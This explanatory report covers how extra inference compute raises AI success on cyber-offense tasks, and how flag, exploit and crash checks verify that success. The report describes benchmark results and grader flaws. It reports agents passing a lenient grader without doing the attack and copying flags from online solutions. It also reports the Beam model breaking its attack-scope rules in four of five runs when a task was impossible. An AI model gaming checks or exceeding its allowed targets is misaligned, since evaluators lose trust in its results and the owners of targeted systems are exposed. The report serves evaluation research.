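# Inference scaling on cyber offense tasks, where success can mostly be checked by machine

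## Why cheap checking matters for inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a large language model uses each time it works on a task after training. It is separate from the computation used in training, which developers do once and at great expense. Researchers usually measure inference compute in dollars or in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reads a 2,000-token question and writes a 3,000-token answer has used 5,000 tokens.

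For years, most progress in AI came from more training. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, developers have also improved results by letting a model work longer or try more often on the same task, both of which use more inference compute. Inference scaling is how success changes as inference compute rises. Success rises steeply on some tasks and almost not at all on others, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether a machine can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

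In offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, it seems that machines can often check whether an attempt succeeded. If so, an attacker with a mediocre model and a large budget might match an attacker with a much better model. This matters to defenders, and also to governments, because some AI rules single out models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

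Extra compute can go into one longer attempt, in which the model can notice errors and change course (serial scaling), or into several separate attempts (parallel scaling). For example, 10 million tokens can be used for a single attempt or divided among ten attempts of 1 million each. The token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt, and evaluators have been raising it by factors of ten. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the budget rose from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed 10 million. Parallel attempts are usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A pass@10 of 40 percent means that ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success.

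### From many guesses to one good answer

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking two proposed factors takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI solver is good enough if checking is much easier than solving.

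Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt. A hundred independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 63 percent of the time, and five hundred will do so more than 99 percent of the time. Right answers are too rare to find by taking the most common answer, but a verifier will find any that exist by checking every answer.

Brown (2025), an Oxford thesis on repeated sampling, found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample often rose in step with the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. On every task in the thesis that had an automatic check, the small model Llama-8b, sampled many times, beat a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o.

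All of this depends on the verifier being right. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and *f* the chance that an attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the answer it ends up with is correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + *f*)

and the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With *p* at 1 percent and *f* at 0.1 percent, the accepted answer is right 91 percent of the time. With both at 1 percent it is a coin toss. A bigger budget makes it more certain that some answer will pass, and no more likely that the answer is correct.

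Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They took two sets of simple programming problems and used the original unit tests (small automatic checks that run a program on sample inputs) as the verifier. A much longer set of hidden tests determined whether a program was actually correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the short tests and failed the long ones, so some of them could not match one attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made. When the researchers applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed the short tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Rejecting a correct solution does less damage, because the system can try again.

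### A board game as the clearest case

A game's fixed rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play out lines of moves by itself, as many as its compute budget allows. A line that ends badly wastes only computation. This makes games a clean setting for measuring how much one kind of compute can substitute for the other.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network proposes promising moves in a position and estimates which player is ahead, and the search uses those proposals to explore further sequences of moves and replies. A larger search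 uses more computation per move and produces stronger play, so inference compute can be adjusted by changing the size of the search.

The Hex boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pairing. Jones then gave each snapshot an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess, and set the top of the scale using a program that plays Hex perfectly on these boards.

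During training, the search tree had 64 nodes. To measure the trade-off between training and playing compute, Jones took snapshots from the 9×9 Hex board, varied the tree at playing time from 1 to 512 nodes, and looked for combinations of the two that reached the same rating. These combinations fell along straight lines on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the playing compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to one node and could not shrink further. This ratio is a training–inference exchange rate, meaning the extra inference compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute at equal performance.

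Jones had not expected search during play to substitute so easily for training. Jones's explanation is that search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

In a second result, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. A toy contest gives the same odds if each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex may work the same way, with each side drawing from a pool of strategies and the better draw winning, but treats the matching odds as a coincidence until other games show them too. The toy contest also leaves out the difficulty of checking, since comparing two numbers takes almost no compute and never gives a wrong answer.

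Even Hex does not quite meet that standard. A tree of a few hundred nodes covers only a small fraction of the possible games, so for most lines of play the search uses the network's estimate of who is ahead instead of the actual result. Jones also warns that the smooth relation between compute and strength could be specific to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which reduces that concern for training, but it does not test the exchange rate.

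### The 2023 estimate

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended the question from games to language models in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They compared several techniques that shift compute between training and inference, including tree search, pruning (removing parts of a network so that it takes less compute to run) and repeated sampling. Their rule of thumb was that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. For example, AlphaCode, a program-writing model, could perform as well with a tenth of the training compute if it used 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute for repeated sampling.

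Villalobos and Atkinson separately considered tasks where a machine can easily check solutions and failures do little harm, so a system can keep generating solutions until it finds a valid one. For such tasks, they estimated that a developer could usefully increase inference compute by six orders of magnitude and save three orders of magnitude of training compute. Their examples were writing a program that has to pass automatic tests and formally proving a mathematical statement. They doubted that many economically relevant tasks would qualify, but they listed hacking and chip design in a footnote as relevant possibilities.

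Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the estimates. The table gives three of them in orders of magnitude, along with the calculated ratio between the two columns.

| Technique | Largest span in training | Largest span in inference | Inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
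| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

Cheap checking lets inference compute substitute for training compute over a much wider range, as the last column shows. The trade extends to six orders of magnitude of inference, a factor of a million, while other methods run out after one or two. The exchange rate is the worst of the three, at two orders of inference for each order of training. If one attempt costs ten cents, a million attempts cost $100,000. On a single problem, that would match what a model with a thousand times the training compute could do at the ordinary inference cost. Few people would pay this to fix a bug in a spreadsheet, but some might pay it for a way into a valuable system.

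These figures predate reasoning models, so they may no longer hold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores on GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, models trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either number fits the general rule of 2023. Gains from more tokens also levelled off in every release period. But a model cannot check its answers to a science exam against the key, so the comparison does not test the six-for-three estimate. Only measurements on cyber tasks can show whether that estimate still holds for them.

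### Why hacking looks like a candidate

The results of hacking usually show in how a machine behaves. For example, a programmer's mistake in a program that opens image files might let an oversized image overwrite memory that belongs to something else. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, though the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *vulnerability* more broadly as a weakness in a system that a threat could exploit. An image that makes the program crash is a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real. The essay *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* describes the norm among hackers that nobody earns credit for arguing that a flaw exists, however convincingly, until someone has made the system fail.

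Some misuses of memory don't cause a visible crash. A sanitizer is a tool inside a test version of the program that detects such misuse, stops the program and reports it. An exploit goes further than a proof of concept by using the flaw to do something forbidden. It can be a program or an input, such as an image file that makes the image viewer leak a private document. IEEE's *Exploit* describes the vulnerability as a flaw that exists in theory and the exploit as what turns it into an attack.

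Much of the testing of AI models uses capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format borrowed from security competitions. The player must find and exploit a vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, the flag, which might be in a file that ordinary visitors to a website cannot read. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. A cyber range is a larger test environment, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. One example is a mock company whose payroll database sits behind several other machines. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes ranges as safe and legal places for people to practise. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent finishes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

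Heelan had AI agents (models that use tools and act on the results) write exploits, and in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* arrives at nearly the same conditions as the 2023 report. Heelan argues that an agent can trade tokens for results only if it has an environment it can search without human help and a verifier that is accurate, fast and automatic. Exploit writing has both. An exploit lets its user do something the system forbids, so the verifier runs the exploit and checks whether the forbidden thing has happened. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), makes a stronger claim: "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research."

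That enthusiasm is about exploit research, which is only part of hacking. Heelan adds a third consideration, which corresponds to the 2023 condition that failures do little harm: whether the agent can search for a solution offline and use it afterwards. Someone with a private copy of a program can fail many times without anyone noticing. An intruder in a live network has to search while moving through it, and one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. The footnote's term "hacking" therefore covers some work that fits both conditions well and some that fits the second badly.

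### Three questions inside "verifiable"

People who call a task verifiable may mean that the evaluator can check the result, that the agent can check it while working, or that the check captures the real goal. A task can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

An evaluator often has information that the solver lacks. Wei notes that checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the answer key, which someone had to prepare beforehand. Checking a flag is similar, because the organiser hid the string and only has to compare it with the one submitted. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates problems with such privileged information from new problems, where the solver may have only a weaker check. A real attacker faces the second kind, since there is no organiser to confirm that the string is correct.

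McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps an agent to know whether it has succeeded. Their models could submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. Some runs used oracle feedback, in which the model is told during the attempt whether its submission matches the evaluator's answer. In the other runs, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that the models answered without tools, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without. The advantage of oracle feedback was smaller on a software engineering benchmark (16.0 points against 12.7) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks, two of which let the model run code and so test some of its own work. The study's cyber runs all used oracle feedback, so they show what a model can do when it learns at once that it has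 succeeded, but not how it would compare with a model that has to work this out for itself.

Checks also seem to help more in the middle of an attempt than at the end, once there is enough budget to act on the results. In a small experiment, *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested one model, Sonnet 4, on fifteen hard coding tasks under equal token budgets. Separate samples solved 80 percent of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78 percent with 5,000, a difference within the noise. An agent that used feedback to revise its work started lower, at 58 percent, but took a large lead with 5,000 tokens, solving 93 percent, and reached nearly 100 percent with 20,000.

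A check can also work flawlessly and still measure the wrong thing. A crash proves that a program mishandled an input, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. An agent that captures a flag has obtained the string, whether or not a defender would have caught it. Heelan considers CTF results not very informative about the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in well-defended software, which is what many people want to know about.

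A task is near-verifiable if it has an automatic check that is easy to run and right in most cases, but that can accept wrong solutions or miss part of the goal. Ordinary programming with unit tests is an example. We need records of actual checks and runs to determine how much of cyber offense is near-verifiable, and how much extra inference compute has increased success there.

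## How flags and exploit checks confirm success

A program checks a flag by comparing the string the player submits with the organiser's copy. It accepts the submission if the two match, without examining the attack.

In one task from *Cybench*, the target is a website that asks for several one-time passwords at login. The agent starts with a short description of the goal, a copy of the site's code and the address of a server that runs the site. It types a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. The copy contains a dummy flag, and only the server has the real one. To get the real flag, the agent has to find a username and password left in the code, find a bug in the site's one-time password check, and use both against the server.

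The agent can submit only one answer, so it cannot work through a list of guesses. The run ends when it submits or reaches the step limit. The evaluation program also searches the output of the agent's commands and counts the task as solved if the flag appears there, even if the agent never submits it.

An agent can often recognise a flag without anyone confirming it. The flag in the login task consists of the competition's name and year, followed by readable words in curly brackets. Failed attempts are unlikely to produce text in that form, since a failed attack usually returns an error message and a failed decryption returns gibberish. The agent can therefore check its own attempts and keep trying until such a string appears, which makes extra inference compute useful even without oracle feedback. The form is not always enough, because the agent also has to know whether the string came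 from the server or from the local copy, which contains a dummy flag. Outside competitions, the valuable files on a company's network are not labelled this way.

### A flag inside real software

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly use small programs with deliberately planted flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) puts flags behind real flaws in widely used software. It uses 898 flaws that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

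For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. The target runs on a separate machine, which the agent can reset and attack again as often as the time limit allows. This is close to Heelan's description of a good search problem, since a failed try only uses up time.

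The environment generates a fresh flag and stores it where no legitimate command can read it. An agent cannot have memorised a flag that did not exist during its training, so a correct submission is strong evidence of unauthorized code execution. But a correct submission does not show which flaw the agent used, because large programs often contain several, and some are easier to exploit than the one the task is meant to test.

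ExploitGym therefore has a second step. Another AI agent, the judge, reads the full record of the attempt and the files the first agent produced, and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. An attempt succeeds only if it captures the flag and the judge accepts it.

Only the second step of the check relies on a language model's judgment. To test its reliability, two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and both of its errors were accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. For most models, the team used both judges and asked people to settle disagreements. Opus 4.6 was the only judge for the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and of Opus 4.6 itself, which the researchers carried out with Anthropic. The hand-labelled attempts included 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, so Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted about 7 percent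 of them. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be errors, too few to change the overall findings.

### What ExploitGym found

Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per flaw, with a two-hour limit, and switched off the targets' usual defenses. Special access programs removed the safety filters on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. When the researchers switched OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had run any commands. The results therefore measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. In the table, the number of rejected flags is the number captured minus the number of successes.

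| Model | Flags captured | Flags the judge rejected | Successes | Successes with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 69 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 90 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 11 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Across all seven models, the judge rejected 206 of 575 captured flags, or 36 percent. In most of the rejected attempts that the researchers read, the agent came across a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the intended one and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for a new one.

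The team repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on. Some randomise where a program keeps its code and data in memory, and others limit the damage a flaw can do. Only 69 of the 369 successes remained, all from the three strongest models. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes against 12 without the protections and 8 against 3 with them.

Extra time helped Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 24 percent, so the researchers extended the two-hour limit to six hours for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within 30 minutes and gained almost nothing afterwards, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau. But Opus 4.6 had used only 67 minutes on average under the two-hour limit, so it often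 stopped early. The six-hour curve therefore doesn't show how it would have done if something had made it continue.

The stronger models also cost less per success. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per flaw, counting failures, or about $260 per success. GPT-5.4 cost about $420 per success and Opus 4.6 about $1,300. These averages cover flaws of very different difficulty, and the paper gives no cost for Mythos Preview.

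The models can probably do more than a single attempt shows. Across all the runs, including the six-hour ones, they exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, while the best model exploited 157 in two hours. Nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable, because the benchmark doesn't have a reference exploit for every one.

### Lists of outcomes and patched copies

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 critical web application flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Not every successful attack on a web application reveals a secret string, so the grader monitors the application and accepts any of eight outcomes, such as making the site stop responding, changing its database, or logging in as the administrator. In the first tests, the best agents exploited up to 13 percent of the flaws, given five attempts and a description of each flaw.

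Each outcome needs its own detector, and two of these were too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), three of whom had helped make CVE-Bench, audited its grader in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but did not check whether the database had carried it out. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a request, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

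The other faulty detector was meant to show that an agent had tricked the application into contacting a forbidden server. The agent shared a network with that server, so it could contact the server directly. When the auditors blocked this direct access, success rates fell by 10 percent.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included fixes from the audit, and that version 2.1 replaced file upload, one of the accepted outcomes, with running code on the server, which is harder. It also lists a 90 percent score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score was measured on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, so it may include some of the false successes that the later versions exclude.

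*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each exploit on two copies of the same software. Its 40 flaws come from 25 real systems, and companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for each. An exploit has to work on the vulnerable copy and fail on a copy with the flaw repaired. In one system, for example, any user could delete another user's project. The evaluation program runs the agent's exploit on both copies and checks whether the project disappears only from the vulnerable one. This ties the exploit to a particular flaw without an AI judge.

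With up to three attempts, the best agent in 2025 exploited 67.5 percent of the flaws when given their details. When agents had to find a flaw themselves, the best score was 12.5 percent. The check for that harder task can be too strict, because an exploit of an unreported flaw would also work on every repaired copy. It would not count unless it also disrupted something else that the program monitors, such as the server's availability. BountyBench seems to have had no published outside audit like CVE-Bench's.

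### Correct flags without the intended attack

The audit by Zhu, Jin and colleagues also covered Cybench and found no fault with its tasks or its answer check. Two of Cybench's makers were on the audit team, but the verdict is plausible for what the audit checked, because the flags are hard to guess and every task has a scripted solution that shows it can be solved. A later study looked at what agents actually did and found problems that the audit had not.

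*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. AI judges read each record to find where the attack took place and where the flag first appeared. People reviewed the flags that appeared only in an agent's reasoning.

Of 1,056 captured flags, 72.9 percent followed an attack that the agent had carried out. Another 10.9 percent came from reasoning that human reviewers confirmed, as when an agent solves a puzzle without running anything. The other 16.2 percent had no such support. An accepted answer was therefore right about 84 percent of the time, which is the value of *p* / (*p* + *f*) in the formula for repeated attempts. On Cybench it was right only 69 percent of the time. These figures are approximate. When security researchers rechecked a sample without seeing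 the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a solution was genuine but only 86.7 percent of the verdicts that there was no attack, so some of the unsupported flags were probably legitimate.

Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed, meaning the agent could read them in the environment without first carrying out an attack. Designers can fix this by moving the flag, but they may need many runs to notice the problem, because only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Exposed flags matter more as the number of attempts grows, because a single attempt that finds one counts as success under pass@k.

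The flags that ExploitGym's judge rejected are harder to prevent. The agent did break in, but through a different flaw, and no designer can find and close every other route through a program as large as a browser engine. This happens because the check tests the outcome instead of the method. Whether these cases are errors depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company deciding how urgently to repair one flaw needs to exclude them, but someone asking whether an agent can break into a system should count them, since an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

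Published solutions cause a different problem, because organisers and players often post them after a competition and they can end up in a model's training data or search results. *CTFusion* (2026) proposes testing agents in live competitions, before anyone has published solutions. Milner and colleagues report that its agents scored 14.4 percent on an older collection of challenges and 6.3 percent in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Web search raised one agent's score from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

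In their own study, Milner and colleagues traced only 17 flags to memory or outside sources. That count probably leaves out some cases where published solutions helped, because an agent that remembers a method and carries it out has still performed the attack. Fresh flags, as in ExploitGym, stop an agent from reciting a memorised answer but not from reusing a memorised method. Live competitions and recently discovered flaws prevent both until someone publishes the solutions.

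Faulty environments can produce false successes as well as failures. Milner and colleagues describe two runs that counted as solved even though the agent never had access to its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge well known and produced the correct flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it found the organisers' solution online and copied the flag.

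A small experiment suggests that impossible tasks encourage this kind of behaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan tested a model called Beam on a CTF exercise with rules about which systems it was allowed to attack. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam never broke the rules in five runs where it could find the flag without doing so, but broke them in four of the five runs where it could not succeed otherwise. Evaluators can prevent many of these cases by running a known solution before each test and checking that the target responds, as Cybench's makers do.

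### Correct work that earns no flag

A flag check gives no credit for an attack that nearly succeeds. If an agent finds both weaknesses in the Cybench login task but makes a mistake in the final request, it scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. Cybench partly addresses this by dividing tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the bug. In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five correctly. However, the questions also guide the agent, so the results are not comparable with those of an unaided attempt. Cyber ranges similarly use milestones to measure partial progress.

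*ExploitBench* (2026) measures partial progress without giving such hints. It covers 41 flaws in V8. It divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Programs check all 16, with no AI judge. The checks for the more advanced capabilities run the exploit several times with different memory layouts, so an exploit that works with only one layout fails.

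ExploitBench requires the exploit to succeed in every round and acknowledges that this gives too little credit to one that works only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability is valuable because an attacker may get only one chance. But an exploit that works one time in three may be good enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any of them in the standard setup, although many reached the earlier stages.

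ExploitGym scores a single outcome, so an agent earns credit only if it runs code and gets the flag. An agent that learns to read a program's private memory could do real harm, but it earns nothing for that alone. Partial scores can fix this if evaluators know in advance which steps matter, but they help less when an agent finds a promising route that nobody anticipated.

An agent may also miss a flag for reasons other than lack of skill. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, which may be why it had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6. Milner and colleagues counted any attempt that reached $3 in model costs as a failure, even if the agent was close to the flag. A larger budget can help an agent finish an attempt that was cut off this way, but it doesn't prevent refusals.

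### Which suites are saturated

Cybench became saturated in early 2026, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them. In 2024, the best models solved only those complete tasks that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89 percent on single attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100 percent. The tests used 35 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models.

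Despite the identical scores, Mythos Preview had more than ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym. A perfect score on Cybench also does not prove that a model carried out every intended attack, because many of the Cybench flags in Milner and colleagues' study lacked support.

CVE-Bench may also be close to saturation, although the 90 percent score on its first version is not conclusive. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, recalls in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. His team had dismissed those tests by late 2025, before ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Cheng and colleagues likewise found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview when it was released in April 2026.

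By September, Cybench was no longer among the cyber capability tests listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The list included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Mythos 5.1 scored well above Claude Opus 5 on both.

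## How a reproduced crash confirms a vulnerability

Ordinary programs have no hidden flag to check for, so researchers usually confirm a flaw by finding an input that makes the program crash. They use a sanitizer to catch memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 numbers and a malformed file makes it read a 101st. The program will probably read whatever value is stored there and continue. To catch such errors, developers compile the program (turn its source code into something a computer can run) with a sanitizer switched on, which makes the compiler add checks around risky operations such as reading memory. If a check fails, the program stops and prints a report that names the type of error and lists the function calls that led to it. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside the space set aside. Other sanitizers catch the use of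 memory that the program never filled with data.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that attribute more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors.

A sanitizer report is stronger evidence than a model's statement because anyone can reproduce it. A language model can describe a flaw convincingly when none exists. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla's complaint that such reports are easy to produce but take a lot of time and effort to answer. A maintainer who receives a crashing input can check the report by running it. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the small test cases in Anthropic's reports let Mozilla's engineers confirm each bug quickly.

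The sanitizer also helps the agent during an attempt. In one CyberGym task, an agent had to reproduce a flaw in how a program reads a certain image format. It searched the source code for the function named in the description, found a sample image and made one section of it too short. The program did not crash, so the agent added one byte to the file, and the sanitizer then reported a memory error. Anthropic calls such a tool a task verifier and reports that the feedback lets an agent keep revising until it succeeds.

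### The two-build check

A crash shows that a program has some flaw, but a test may ask for a particular one. Evaluators therefore run the input on a vulnerable and a patched version of the program, as BountyBench does with exploits. If crash(version, *x*) is 1 when input *x* crashes that version and 0 when it does not, the result is

pass(*x*) = crash(vulnerable, *x*) × [1 − crash(patched, *x*)]

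This equals 1 only if the input crashes the vulnerable version and does not crash the patched one.

| Vulnerable version | Patched version | Result | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | No crash | Pass | The input triggered a flaw that the patched version no longer has |
| Crashes | Crashes | Fail | The input triggered a different flaw, or the repair was incomplete |
| No crash | No crash | Fail | The input triggered nothing that the sanitizer can detect |
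| No crash | Crashes | Fail | The input triggered a flaw that a later change introduced |

A crash in the vulnerable version shows that the input triggers some flaw, and the absence of a crash in the patched version rules out flaws that both versions share. Suppose an image viewer has flaw A in the code that reads colours and flaw B in the code that reads captions, and the patched version repairs only A. An input that triggers B crashes both versions, so it fails the check. But if the patched version also repairs B, the same input passes, even though the task was to reproduce A.

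### CyberGym's tasks and scores

CyberGym applies this check to 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, a method called fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz saves a crashing input for each flaw and keeps checking whether developers have repaired it. For each flaw, Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for the code change that stopped the saved input from crashing the program, and used the versions of the program before and after that change.

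In the standard setup, called Level 1, the agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version and a short description of the flaw, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the developers' notes on the patch. A typical project has almost 400,000 lines of code. The agent can test inputs on the vulnerable version but never sees the patched one, so it can tell when it has triggered a flaw, but not whether that flaw is the one described.

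Reproducing a flaw is much harder than checking the result, which only requires running the program twice. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9 percent of the flaws, the most of any model without extended reasoning. Extra inference compute helped some models more than others. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's success rate from 7.7 to 22.0 percent on a 300-task subset, while extended reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly. Four agent programs built on GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, almost twice as many as the best of them alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced only about 10 percent of the flaws whose known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes. These flaws make up two-thirds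 of the benchmark.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. *CyberGym*, a page from the same online summary of Anthropic's system card that gives the Cybench results, lists single-attempt scores for several Claude models. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model, OpenAegis, and allowed it one hour per task. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to four hours. The highest score in the table comes from Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* shows that this score belongs to MDASH, a system of several models.

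| System | Score (percent) | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9 | 2025, up to 100 steps, no extended reasoning |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 2025, up to 100 steps, 300 tasks only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 | One attempt |
| OpenAegis | 58.1 | One attempt, one hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | One attempt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83 | One attempt |
| GLM-5.3 | 85.3 | One attempt, four hours |
| MDASH | 95.95 | Several models working together |

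These setups differ too much to show how much of the gain came from inference compute. GLM 5.2, for instance, scored 43.3 percent with one hour in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Its successor scored about twice that with four hours, but the agent software had changed too. A better method can also make up for having less time. When Yang and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, it scored 46.5 percent in 15 minutes, slightly more than in an hour without the procedure.

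Anthropic has said that Opus 4.5 was close to solving every CyberGym task in late 2025. That does not fit a score of 51 percent, unless Anthropic was counting several attempts per task.

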